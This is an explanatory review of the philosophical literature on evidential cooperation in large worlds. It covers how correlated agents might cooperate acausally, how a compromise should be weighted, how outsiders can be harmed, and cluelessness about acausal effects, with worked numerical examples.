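In an infinite universe, there may be no simple answer. If every physically possible arrangement of matter occurs infinitely often, there are infinitely many good twins and infinitely many evil ones. MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule on which one act is better than another if its expected value is higher in every sufficiently large region centred on you. By this rule, acting is better if the good twins' contribution is greater than the evil twins' in all such regions. But the rule's ranking of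 acts can change if the same people, with the same welfare, live in different places, and many philosophers would find that hard to accept. MacAskill and colleagues conclude only that the wager probably still holds if you want to avoid saying that most infinite worlds are incomparable.

### Can agents with opposite goals gain from cooperating?

In Christiano's wormhole game, cooperating saves more lives than it takes, so an impartial evaluator should accept the harm. She can't justify the harm in the same way when some of the correlated agents are evil twins. If you save ten lives and your evil twin kills ten people because he wants fewer people to exist, the net number of lives saved is zero. With many twins, the net number depends on how many of them are evil.

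Counting goals instead of lives doesn't help either. If an outcome is worth v to you, it is worth −v to someone with exactly opposite goals, so giving both sets of goals equal weight makes every outcome equally good. No agreement could make both of you better off. In Treutlein's model, agents can gain from trade when they differ in how much of one goal they have to give up to advance another. Between exact opposites, the rate is always one for one. Treutlein notes that it makes no sense for agents who can't gain from trade to take part in ECL.

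If the two sides differ in size, an equally weighted sum favours the larger one. Suppose 1,000 agents have one goal, 900 have the opposite goal, and each can produce 10 units for either side. If everybody works for their own side, the majority ends up with +1,000 and the minority with −1,000. The sum is highest if everybody works for the majority, which then ends up with +19,000 and the minority with −19,000. A member of the minority has no reason of her own to agree to this. Treutlein similarly objects that some ways of combining agents' goals can leave an agent worse off than no compromise would.

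Agents can also have nothing to trade even if they don't want opposite things. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples. Each has a hundred tons of steel. Any steel one uses for the other's goal can't be used for their own, so they gain nothing by cooperating. But the king's staples don't destroy any paperclips, so the queen suffers no direct harm if they each make what they want.

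Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible. For example, a society's citizens can be both happy and virtuous.

Agents who disagree about every issue can still gain from cooperating if they differ in which issues matter most to them. Suppose Alice and Bob govern distant cities. Alice values monuments at 10 and church bells at 1 in each city. Bob values monuments at −1 and bells at −10. If each follows their own taste, Alice's city has both and Bob's has neither, so Alice gets +11 and Bob gets −11. If both cities have monuments and no bells, Alice gets +20 and Bob gets −2. Each gives up 1 unit at home and gains 10 from the other's city. If Bob instead valued monuments at −10 and bells at −1, his values would be the exact opposite of Alice's, and nothing they did could benefit both of them.

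Campaigns to spread moral views may be a real example of partly opposed goals. As Treutlein points out, someone who campaigns for her values gets evidence that others are campaigning for theirs, and the efforts may neutralize each other. If two opposed groups each spend a million dollars with no net effect on opinion, both would do better to spend the money on a hospital they both want. Groups with exactly opposite goals don't have this option, because each wants to prevent whatever the other wants to build.

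## Can cooperation between correlated agents harm those left out?

A deal can benefit all its participants and still harm other people. If two groups stop campaigning against each other and build a hospital together, both gain, but a family living on the site may lose its home. Whether correlated agents would take such a loss into account depends on how they decide what to do for one another and on who is included in the deal.

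### One goal for all participants

Oesterheld proposes that all the cooperating agents act on the same compromise utility function, a single measure of how good an outcome is for all of them together:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here u₁ measures how well an outcome satisfies the first agent's goals, u₂ the second agent's, and so on. The λs are nonnegative weights.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi justifies using a sum. Suppose that whenever every agent likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. If the compromise also obeys the usual axioms of expected utility, it has to be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. But the theorem barely constrains the weights, and you could satisfy it by putting all the weight on your own goals.

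Oesterheld argues for impartial weights, which don't favour whoever is choosing. Suppose two agents each count the other's goals at 80% of their own, and each can either gain 10 units or give the other 11. Each values giving at only 8.8 units, so both keep their 10, although both would have had 11 if both had given. Oesterheld suspected, without proof, that biased weights always forgo gains like this, and Treutlein later proved a version of the claim. If each agent's actions contribute separately to everyone's totals, and agents can shift smoothly between goals, then agents who use different weights always miss some outcome that is better for at least one of them and worse for nobody.

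Under equal weights, harm to any participant lowers u*. If an act would gain you 5 units but make another participant lose 8, u* falls by 3, so you refrain. Your refraining is evidence that other participants refrain from similar acts that would hurt you. But if the act instead gave 1 unit each to 20 participants, u* would rise by 12, and you should go ahead even though one participant would still lose 8 units.

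#### Choosing the weights

Utility has no natural scale. If you multiply all your utilities by 100, they describe the same preferences, but you count for 100 times as much in a sum of everyone's utilities. One remedy is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Oesterheld objects that this can make the compromise a bad deal for some participants. In his example, a millionaire who compromises with a beggar spends half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return.

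Another remedy is to rescale everyone's utilities to have the same variance. Treutlein shows that this can fail too, with an example in which one player can give up 1 unit to save another from losing 3. The second player can do nothing for the first that she wouldn't do anyway. Their utilities already have equal variance, so maximizing the sum requires the first player to make the sacrifice. This leaves her worse off than if there had been no compromise, even though she is part of the deal.

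Oesterheld therefore suggests choosing weights that give every participant the same expected gain. He admits that this leaves open what the gain is measured from and whether agents who contribute more should get more.

An agent who expects to gain from cooperating can also end up losing. In one of his examples, two players will each control a cake machine. Both machines will make the same flavour, either strawberry or vanilla, but the players don't yet know which. Player 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and player 2 the reverse. Each can send herself one cake or send the other player 1.2 cakes. If they compromise by maximising the equally weighted sum of their utilities, whoever prefers the flavour gets all 2.2 cakes. If a cake is worth 2 units to someone who prefers its flavour and 1 unit to someone who doesn't, and the two flavours are equally likely, each player expects 2.2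 units from the compromise and 1.5 from keeping her own cake. But if the machines make vanilla, player 1 gets nothing, when she could have had 1 unit by refusing. An updateless player accepts this loss because she would have agreed to the compromise before she knew the flavour.

#### A means to one's own ends

An agent can act on u* without caring about the other participants. Oesterheld thinks agents adopt it only because doing so serves the goals they already have, and he compares this to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic because her neighbours punish people who don't. Christiano's impartial players, by contrast, value strangers' lives to begin with.

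This matters a great deal to outsiders. In another of Oesterheld's examples, the players in the letter game are 20 sadists, and the prizes are hours spent torturing a slave. If we read the original payoffs as hours, each sadist gets 38 hours when everyone cooperates and 5 when everyone defects, raising the total from 100 hours to 760. If the players are exact copies, a sadist who cooperates should expect 660 more hours of torture, all but 33 of them from the other players' letters. A compromise among the sadists counts every extra hour as a benefit, because u* contains no term for the slaves.

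### Helping agents who can't help you

Agents can cooperate even if they can't repay those who help them. In Chi and Aldred's three-agent example, A can help only B, B only C, and C only A, yet all three gain if they reason alike.

Oesterheld's version has six people in a circle, each of whom can keep $2 or give the next person $5. Everyone gets $5 if all of them give and $2 if none do. A selfish player should give if doing so raises the probability that the person before her gives by more than 40 percentage points, however many people are in the circle. If the players instead met repeatedly and relied on rewards and punishments, each player's response would have to travel around the whole circle, and one person who failed to pass it on would stop it.

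Treutlein notes that arrangements like this allow larger gains from trade, but can also let in players who benefit nobody. Oesterheld gives an example in which the players stand in a long line instead of a circle. The last player can't help anyone, but she still gets $5 if the player before her gives. The players give as long as they don't know their positions. If they do know, the first player keeps her $2, because there is nobody before her to give her anything. The second player can predict this and keeps his, and so on down the line until nobody gives. Updateless players would go on giving even after learning their positions.

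The same reasoning can protect the weak from attack. Oesterheld imagines the leader of a powerful civilization that discovers a primitive one. Her advisers want to destroy it and take its resources. If she agrees, this is evidence that stronger civilizations elsewhere destroy weaker ones, and hers may be one of the weaker ones. She therefore has a selfish reason to spare the primitive civilization, even though it can never do anything for her. She loses this reason if she learns that hers is the most powerful civilization, unless she is updateless.

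### Who counts as a participant?

Oesterheld thinks participants can safely exclude agents who don't engage in acausal cooperation at all. Every participant knows this rule won't exclude her, so she has no reason to fear following it. Excluding agents for having inconvenient goals is riskier, because if you look for reasons to leave them out, other agents are probably looking for reasons to leave you out.

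Some agents who accept the reasoning behind acausal cooperation still can't benefit from it. To benefit, an agent has to care about what happens in distant places, and others have to be able to work out what she wants and provide it. Oesterheld's imaginary Namuhs understand acausal cooperation very well, but they care only about members of their own species, whose bodies couldn't exist under our laws of physics, so nothing that happens here makes any difference to them.

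Many beings can suffer but have no acausal influence. Oesterheld mentions young children, most or all non-human animals, and Alice, a causal decision theorist who would defect against her own copy. An agent gains nothing acausally by being kind to any of them, so they have no terms of their own in u*. Oesterheld still cares about them for their own sake, and treats this as a clear case where acausal cooperation differs from ordinary morality.

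Outsiders can still affect the sum if participants care about them. Suppose a policy would give the participants 10 units of benefit and cause a herd of animals 50 units of harm. If the participants' concern gives the animals 10% of the weight they would have as full members, the harm lowers u* by only 5 units, and the policy goes ahead. The participants would reject the policy only if that weight were above 20%, and nothing about acausal influence guarantees that it will be.

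### A trade between two groups

In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works out when two groups can make a deal that both expect to benefit from. In one example, Alice wants only paperclips. A paperclip costs her $6 to make and a staple costs $1, so she can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up. Bob wants only staples, and both items cost him $6, so he can make one paperclip for each staple he gives up.

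Suppose Alice and Bob are the only agents and each has an influence of 0.1 on the other. A deal is possible only if the product of their influences and their rates of exchange is greater than 1. Their rates of exchange are 6 and 1, so the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, and they can't make a deal.

Now suppose there are many paperclip makers like Alice and many staple makers like Bob. Each has an influence of 0.1 on members of the other group and 0.2 on the other members of their own. As in Chi and Aldred's model, the main cost is now what agents with the same goals give up, and Finnveden's condition becomes

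(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) × 6 = 1.5

This is greater than 1, so a deal is possible.

Suppose each group has 1,000 members, and the deal is that each paperclip maker gives up one paperclip to make six staples, while each staple maker gives up x staples to make x paperclips. If Alice follows the deal, she should expect about 200 more paperclip makers to give up a paperclip each, and 100 more staple makers to make x paperclips each, so she gains if x is more than 2. If Bob follows it, he should expect 600 more staples from the paperclip makers and 200x fewer from his own group, so he gains if x is less than 3. If x is 2.5, Alice should expect 50 more paperclips overall from following the deal, and Bob should expect 100 more staples.

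The 1.5 in Finnveden's formula is the ratio of these two limits. It doesn't depend on the size of the groups, because the larger group can give less per member. If influence within each group were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the ratio would be 0.67, and no value of x would satisfy both sides.

The formula covers only the gains and losses of the two groups. Suppose each paperclip maker who switches to staples also poisons a well used by people in neither group. When Alice follows the deal, she should expect about 200 more poisoned wells, but the formula still gives 1.5 and both groups still want the deal. They would have a reason to stop only if they cared about the people who drink from the wells, or if those people were participants too.

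### When two players gain at a third's expense

Adding the victims to the deal doesn't always solve the problem. In a game from Finnveden's appendix, three players each have a button. Call them Ivy, Jo and Kim:

- Ivy's button takes $1 each from Ivy and Kim, and gives Jo $3.
- Jo's button takes $1 each from Jo and Kim, and gives Ivy $3.
- Kim's button takes $1 from Kim, and gives Ivy and Jo $1 each.

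| | Ivy | Jo | Kim | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody presses | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ivy and Jo press | +$2 | +$2 | −$2 | +$2 |
| All three press | +$3 | +$3 | −$3 | +$3 |

The players can also send one another money. If all three press, Ivy and Jo could compensate Kim, but payments only redistribute the total of $3. Ivy and Jo each want at least $2, because they can get that much without Kim. Kim wants at least $0, because that is what she gets if nobody cooperates. Together they want at least $4, so no set of payments can satisfy all three.

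Finnveden expects Ivy and Jo to leave Kim out. Ivy can reason that if she cooperates with Jo at Kim's expense, Jo will probably do the same, and that is enough reason for her to do it. Since the other two will press anyway, Kim might decide to press as well, because her helping them is evidence that they will pay her something. For example, if each of them sent her 75 cents, she would lose $1.50 instead of $2. Finnveden isn't sure that Kim could reasonably believe this. Even if she could, the deal would leave her worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

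Ivy and Jo might behave better if they didn't know which roles they would have. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the three expects about 67 cents if two players exploit the third, and $1 if all three press. This supports Oesterheld's warning about narrow rules of exclusion, since an agent who exploits outsiders in one game should expect similar agents to exploit her when she is the outsider. But an agent who knows that she will nearly always be in Ivy's position has little reason to heed the warning.

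### What happens if there is no deal?

Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem in which the players either all accept a compromise or all fall back on some default. The players can't communicate, so they don't actually bargain, but he thinks similar agents might independently settle on a well-motivated bargaining rule. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the players' gains over the default and picks the outcome with the highest product. This rule never leaves any player below the default.

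Real agents could also form a smaller group. Treutlein calls a compromise coalitionally stable if no group of players could all do better by breaking away, and he shows that the Nash bargaining solution is sometimes unstable. In one example, three players get 3 units each if they work only for themselves. The Nash solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third about 5.67, although the third can do little for the others. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating without the third, who would then get 3, less than under the Nash solution but the same as if nobody had cooperated.

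Another of his examples is more worrying. Players 1 and 2 have separate projects that happen to benefit player 3. They also share a goal that they could pursue together, which would do nothing for player 3:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each works on their own project | 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Players 1 and 2 pursue their shared goal | 8 | 8 | 5 | 21 |
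| Players 1 and 2 choose acts that help all three | 6 | 6 | 17 | 29 |

An equally weighted sum of all three players' goals is highest in the last row, which is better for everyone than working separately. But players 1 and 2 do even better if they ignore player 3. They compromise only to further their own goals, so they have no reason to prefer a sum over three players to a sum over two. No outcome gives players 1 and 2 the 8 units each that they can get together and also gives player 3 the 15 units she gets if nobody cooperates.

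Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using the first row as the default. He suggests that each player's default should be the best she can do if the others form whatever groups are worst for her, assuming those groups pursue efficient compromises and don't make threats. With this default, a stable outcome always exists if each player's acts contribute separately to everyone's totals. In this example, player 3's default drops from 15 to 5, so she no longer counts as losing anything when the other two cooperate. The compromise is then stable, but she still gets 10 units less than if the others had kept to their own projects. Whether this counts as a harm depends on the baseline, as it did with the farmers and the river.

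A default that allows threats would be worse. In one of Treutlein's two-player examples, both players get 3 without a deal. If one player can threaten, as his fallback, an act that costs him 1 unit and the other player 6, the Nash solution leaves her with only 2.5. Treutlein doubts that threats matter much in ECL, because nobody can make one, but he considers the choice of default an open problem.

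### Should participants include as many others as possible?

In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Lukas Gloor argues against including everyone possible as a way to avoid most of these harms. (MSR is an older name for ECL.) Each participant receives only a share of the others' attention, and the share shrinks as more join. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would still include everyone, because it could find the best way to help each of them. But people have to spend time working out what each value system needs, and they do this badly for values they barely understand. Gloor therefore recommends that they mostly cooperate with value systems they know well.

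This rule is narrower than Oesterheld's, but it isn't obviously self-serving. If you help the people whose values you understand, distant civilizations will probably do the same for the people they understand, so someone you leave out may get help elsewhere. But those whose values are rare everywhere can expect little of this help, and it does nothing for a particular animal or villager who suffers because of what you do here.

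Gloor also warns that careless participants can cause harm. Suppose a popular project gives 2 units each to nine value systems and takes 1 unit from a tenth. It scores +17 on an equally weighted sum, so it looks like a good way to cooperate. But some participants had an even better option that would also have helped the tenth. If they all choose the popular project because it is the obvious choice, the tenth value system loses everywhere. Gloor thinks some value systems could "suffer expected harm overall" in this way, even though everyone's actions count as positive. He suggests identifying which value systems lose disproportionately and giving them extra weight.

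He is particularly worried about what he calls superrationalizing, which is following a different rule from the one you think you are following. For example, someone with popular values may decide that a rough estimate of everyone's interests is good enough. She expects others to make equally rough estimates, which would suit her. But people with unpopular values have no such reason to settle for a rough estimate, so her choice is poor evidence about theirs.

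### Which harms does impartial weighting prevent?

A change to Finnveden's game separates the harms that impartial weighting prevents from those it allows. Suppose only Ivy and Jo have buttons. They still gain $2 each if both press, but each press now costs Kim either $1 or $3. An equally weighted sum gives these totals:

| Cost to Kim of each press | Kim's total loss | Sum if Kim counts | Sum if Kim doesn't count |
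| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $2 | +$2 | +$4 |
| $3 | $6 | −$2 | +$4 |

If Kim counts, impartial weighting prevents the $6 loss, which is larger than the others' gain, but allows the $2 loss. Ivy and Jo could compensate her fully for the $2 loss and still keep $1 each, but paying her wouldn't change the total, so impartial weighting gives them no reason to do it. A rule that gives everyone an equal gain would require compensation, but Ivy and Jo would accept that rule only if they couldn't do better without Kim.

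If Kim doesn't count, they press in both cases, and so do the pairs of agents elsewhere whose choices correlate with theirs. A small child or a wild animal in Kim's place is protected only if someone who does count cares what happens to her.

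## What should an agent do when it cannot tell whether its influence harms or helps?

Ivy and Jo know exactly how much each press harms Kim. Someone whose choice influences agents across a very large universe knows far less. She may think her influence on each agent is tiny, or she may have no idea whether the total effect is good or bad. A larger number of agents often helps with the first problem but makes the second worse.

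### Adding up tiny influences

Oesterheld compares tiny influences to coloured balls. Suppose a box contains a million balls, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. Any particular ball is very unlikely to be blue, but there is an over 99% chance that the box contains between 900 and 1,100 blue balls. Similarly, if your choice has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of settling what each of a million agents does, you can be almost certain that it settles what hundreds of them do.

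This no longer works if the chances aren't independent. Suppose a factory fills one box in every thousand entirely with blue balls and puts none in the others. Each ball still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, and the expected number is still 1,000, but your box has a 99.9% chance of containing none. This is the all-or-nothing case in which acting on small influences would be a Pascal's mugging.

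A milder version is more realistic. Suppose one box in ten comes from a factory where 1% of the balls are blue, and the other nine come from a factory that makes no blue balls. Each ball again has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. There is at least a 90% chance that the box contains no blue balls, however big the box is, even though the balls hardly seem connected, since finding a blue one raises the chance that the next is blue to only 1%.

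Someone who is 10% confident that her choices are evidence about strangers' choices is in much the same position, because if she is wrong about one stranger, she is probably wrong about all of them. A 10% chance of influencing 10,000 agents is far too high for a Pascal's mugging, but she still can't be nearly certain that she influences anyone.

A commenter on the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests a way to add up an agent's acausal influences. The agent first identifies the factors that correlated agents have in common, such as shared biases or facts about which kinds of creature are conscious. It then adds up the influences separately for each way those factors could turn out, and weights each total by the probability of that outcome.

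### Can an evidential reasoner play it safe?

*Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that evidential decision theorists can't be risk-averse in moral decisions, even when they are uncertain about distant effects. This means they can't prefer a safe option to a gamble with a higher expected value. Suppose, for example, that you can either save one person from drowning for certain or spin a roulette wheel that has a 1 in 37 chance of landing on 0. If it does, 38 people are saved, and otherwise nobody is. The gamble saves 1.03 lives in expectation. But a cautious person might value each outcome at the square root of the number of lives saved, which gives the certain rescue a score of 1 and the gamble 0.17.

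An evidential decision theorist, though, also treats their choice as evidence about what similar agents choose elsewhere. If a thousand agents face this decision and all match your choice, you are in effect choosing between a thousand certain rescues and a thousand spins. The certain rescues now score √1,000, or 31.6, and the spins score about 31.9, so even the cautious person should gamble. For more cautious people, it takes more agents to make gambling the better choice. If there are infinitely many, Wilkinson argues, the option with the higher expected value is certain to turn out better, so being cautious is no reason to reject it. He assumes that you add up everyone's welfare and count distant people as much as nearby ones.

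His argument has to change if the outcomes are connected. Wilkinson shows that it still works with infinitely many agents if the connection fades as the agents get farther apart, which he thinks is plausible. It is plausible for the luck of a particular rescue, but not for facts that are the same everywhere. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that cooperating saves a life and a 40% chance that it costs one, and 1,000 agents do whatever you do:

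| If all 1,000 cooperate | Expected net lives saved | What could happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each outcome is independent | 200 | Almost certainly between 100 and 300 saved |
| All outcomes depend on one shared fact | 200 | 60% chance of 1,000 saved, 40% chance of 1,000 lost |

A cautious agent could accept the first gamble and refuse the second, where acausal influence only raises the number of lives at stake from one to a thousand. An agent who doubts that cooperation does more good than harm is often unsure about a shared fact of this kind, such as whether some creature can suffer. Wilkinson's argument therefore does not rule out caution when an agent cannot tell whether her influence harms or helps.

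### When the total could be good or bad

In the 60/40 example you have probabilities, but you may have none for the acausal effects of your acts on beings you have never imagined, in situations you know nothing about. Those effects could be good or bad and of any size, and taking them into account might reverse your verdict on any act.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts this concern as valid but not as a special problem for ECL. If the universe is large and acausal influence is real, people's acts have unpredictable acausal effects whether or not they think about them. Someone who ignores acausal influence and campaigns for better conditions on farms is in the same position as someone who tries to cooperate with aliens. Their positions would differ only if the unknown effects cancelled out for the campaign but not for cooperation, and it's hard to see why that would be so.

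This reply is right, but it doesn't make anyone less clueless, because it removes a reason to prefer the campaign without giving a reason to prefer cooperation.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, takes the worry much further and applies it to consequences in general. He argues that to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we have to think that an idealized version of ourselves would expect it to have better consequences across the whole cosmos. Our understanding of those consequences is too coarse to tell us what this idealized self would conclude, so we have no impartial reason to prefer either act.

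DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown good and bad effects cancel in expectation, because discovering one new kind of consequence should change our beliefs about those we haven't discovered, which breaks the symmetry. A reader replied that this helps, because we can correct our estimates in whatever direction the discovery suggests. But DiGiovanni thinks such discoveries suggest several directions at once, and that nobody knows how to weigh them. He thinks any single expected value would therefore be arbitrary, so he uses a range of values instead.

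Critics have also pointed out that people are unaware of many things when they make everyday decisions, yet nobody concludes that they are clueless about what to have for lunch. DiGiovanni answers that cluelessness arises when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. *Announcing*, the notice of a 2026 competition for critiques of his argument, reports that the argument has drawn little public response and no definitive critique.

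#### How far the range spreads

The commenter on the FAQ shows how cluelessness about acausal effects can spread to everything else. Suppose you are 90% confident that there is no acausal influence, in which case some act has an expected value of 10^20. You give acausal influence the remaining 10%. If it is real, you can say only that the act's expected value is somewhere between −5 × 10^50 and 10^51. Weighting each possibility by its probability gives

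lowest value: 0.1 × (−5 × 10^50) + 0.9 × 10^20 ≈ −5 × 10^49

highest value: 0.1 × 10^51 + 0.9 × 10^20 ≈ 10^50

The known benefit of 10^20 is too small to change the rounded total. You can be sure that the expected value is positive only if your confidence in acausal influence is below about 2 in 10^31, and nobody can reasonably be that sure of the answer to an open question in philosophy. Like the evidentialist's wager, the calculation assumes that you can measure stakes on the same scale whether or not acausal influence counts.

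A wide range of possible values doesn't always prevent a decision, because you only need to know how the options differ. Suppose one act is worth u + 3 and another is worth u, where u could be anything from −500 to 1,000. The first act is better whatever u is. Similarly, a factory owner may be clueless about many effects of running a factory, but any that would be the same whether or not she dumps her waste in the river don't matter to her decision about the waste. She is clueless about dumping only if dumping itself has unknown effects that could outweigh the 20 extra polluted rivers.

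### Betting on having no acausal effects

You could try to avoid the problem with a wager, and act as if the universe were small and your choices had only ordinary effects. This might seem reasonable because you know which act is better if acausal influence isn't real, and you are clueless about what to do if it is.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* doesn't endorse this wager, because a person who always assumed she wasn't clueless would have to make many other uncomfortable bets. A reader of *Cluelessness* defends a similar wager. He argues that cluelessness weakens your reasons for your preferred act but doesn't raise any other act above it, so you should still do what you were going to do. Another reader replies that you would no longer be acting for the right reasons. DiGiovanni argues that people who admit to themselves that they are clueless will be more open to a better idea.

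The wager would work if being clueless contributed exactly zero to the sum. In the commenter's example, the contribution ranges from −5 × 10^49 to 10^50, and treating that as zero assumes the precise cancellation that DiGiovanni denies. The reader is partly right, though, because expected values that don't rank two acts also don't rule out choosing the one with a known benefit. The wager is an acceptable way to break a deadlock, but it doesn't show that the act is better.

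This policy also ignores too much. The acausal effects of defecting against an exact copy are clear, and someone who ignored all acausal influence would lose a million dollars to gain a thousand. It seems more sensible to ignore only the effects whose direction you can't judge. An agent who does this still has to count predictable direct harm, such as the extra polluted rivers.

DiGiovanni adds that people have reasons to act that don't depend on total consequences, such as compassion and rules against dishonesty. One reader objected that these values face the same uncertainty because, for all you know, telling the truth leads to more dishonesty everywhere else. Another replied that someone who reasons from rules or virtues isn't making a claim about consequences. The reply seems right about a duty not to lie, but not about a goal of minimizing lies in the universe. Similarly, a special duty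 not to cause harm can still guide an agent that is clueless about its distant effects, but a goal of minimizing harm everywhere can't.

### Should you find out more first?

An uncertain agent would normally look for more information, but some information removes acausal influence. If you know that another agent cooperated, the probability that they did is 1 whatever you do, so your influence on them is zero. The postal worker's forecasts had nearly the same effect in the letter game. This might also limit cooperation with distant superintelligences. If they already know what we do, their choices give them no further evidence about ours, so helping us wouldn't get them anything in return.

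Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* shows that if no agent predicts or observes another's choice, evidence about correlations leaves an agent's expected influence unchanged, as long as the evidence isn't the other agent's choice or an effect of it. Learning how other agents decide may reveal that an agent's influence is higher or lower than it thought, but the agent can't expect it to be lower on average.

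Such evidence can be worth paying for. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and each thinks their influence on the other is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. The average is 0.3, so paying is worth 0.3 × $3 − $1, or −$0.10, and neither should pay. If both can find out which figure is right, a policy of paying only when it is 0.5 is worth

0.5 × (0.5 × $3 − $1) = $0.25

They should therefore find out if it costs each of them less than 25 cents.

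#### Who can influence you?

The results are stranger when influence runs in only one direction. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has the same influence on Carol, and Carol has it on Alice. Nobody has any other influence. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice wants Bob to pay her, and only she can influence him. She should therefore follow the policy of paying whoever can influence her, which means paying Carol. This is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1, or $0.50, to Alice.

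Now suppose the 0.5 reflects ignorance. Each of the three influences is equally likely to be total or absent, and for 10 cents anyone can check one of them. Alice has these options:

| Alice's policy | Expected payment to Carol | Expected receipts from Bob | Cost of checking | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay without checking | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
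| Pay only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |

If Alice checks her own influence on Bob, a Bob who reasons like her checks his influence on Carol. He then refuses to pay half the time, for a reason unrelated to Alice. If she checks Carol's influence on her, Bob checks Alice's influence on him, and he pays exactly when her choice made a difference. Evidential reasoners should therefore investigate who can influence them rather than whom they can influence. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and is still puzzled by it. He is somewhat reassured that in symmetrical cases, such as one with only Alice and Bob, people simply look for evidence that a deal is worthwhile.

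#### Leaving it to someone who knows more

An agent could also leave the decision to a better-informed successor, but the successor's choices may correlate with different agents' choices. Suppose Alice is designing a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against Bob's program. If the two programs were similar enough, hers would have a good reason to cooperate. But if her choice of design is no evidence about what Bob or his program will do, a cooperative program costs her $1 and gains her nothing, so she builds one that defects.

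Finnveden concludes that an evidential reasoner would want its successor to help the agents the reasoner was correlated with when it handed over the decision, and to keep investigating who those agents were. He isn't sure exactly how such a successor should work.

### Rules for the meantime

The practical advice in this literature is fairly modest. In a post for CLR, Gloor suggests, as a rule of thumb, that agents help other participants' values when they can do them a lot of good while giving up little, and that they avoid harming those values for small gains. He points out that this is sensible even for people who reject the acausal argument.

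Because the margins are large, the rule still works if you somewhat misjudge the strength of influence. Suppose you give other participants' values a tenth of the weight of your own, and an act would gain you 5 units and lose them 200. The weighted loss is 20 units, so you refrain, and you would still refrain if the right weight were only a thirtieth. Large margins don't help if you are mistaken about what the others want, since you might then be harming the people you meant to help.

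Gloor admits that the rule is vague and misses much of the possible gain. To do better, he suggests changing projects to do less damage to other values, and perhaps setting aside an hour each month to look for easy ways to help a randomly chosen value system. He expects mistakes, but hopes that people who really try to be impartial will overweight a value system as often as they underweight it. DiGiovanni would probably doubt this symmetry too.

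Chi and Aldred mainly recommend making advanced AI systems cooperative towards other value systems, and this advice applies whether or not the systems have the goals their makers intended. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* leaves most of the details to the future. Oesterheld similarly wants people to promote cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and to make sure their smarter descendants take up acausal cooperation. The effort has to be genuine, because a half-hearted attempt is evidence that other civilizations' attempts are half-hearted too.

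Finnveden would also leave most questions to people who know more about which values exist. He makes an exception for mistakes that successors couldn't undo, such as rushing into a commitment for fear that others will commit first, or learning too much too early.

Buhler thinks people should keep their original priorities because he expects poor guesses about distant values to do more harm than good. But when he published his post, he noted that in 2023 he had still been keen on other speculative projects that rested on equally arbitrary guesses. Ignorance is a problem for people's original priorities too, so they aren't obviously the right default. Even on his view, an agent would lose very little by passing up a trivial gain that would seriously harm others.

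### How much would this change?

There are at least three rough estimates of how much ECL matters, and they measure different things. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Oesterheld thinks acting on ECL is about as good for his own values as ignoring it but having 1.5 to 5 times the resources, with the same increase for the agents who share his values and over whom he has strong acausal influence. His figure is a personal judgement from a conversation, and the FAQ gives no calculation for it.

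The FAQ also reports Christiano's guess that having answers to every relevant question about ECL would be 5 to 10% as valuable as having answers to every relevant question about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). He later added that two of the guesses behind this figure seemed too low.

Finnveden estimates that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as important to benefit distant civilizations in general, compared with benefiting one's own values. This says nothing about how important such work was to begin with. If f is the average overlap between your values and another civilization's, and r is the influence ratio, his multiplier is

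1 + r × (1 − f) / f

With his guess of a third for r, the result depends heavily on how much you already cared:

| Overlap in values (f) | Weight on a random civilization without ECL | Weight with ECL | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.35 | 17 |
| 18% | 0.18 | 0.45 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.3 |

The multiplier is largest for the person who ends up caring least about other civilizations. Finnveden's range depends on his intuition that we would care a bit about alien values even without ECL. His derivation also doesn't consider civilizations with opposed values, or the possibility that our influence is harmful overall.

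These multipliers are small for a theory on which one choice might influence billions of agents, but as Gloor notes, more participants also mean more value systems that need attention. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk did much of the work on ECL, but the center's *Overview* of that work says the subject is not currently one of the center's research priorities.
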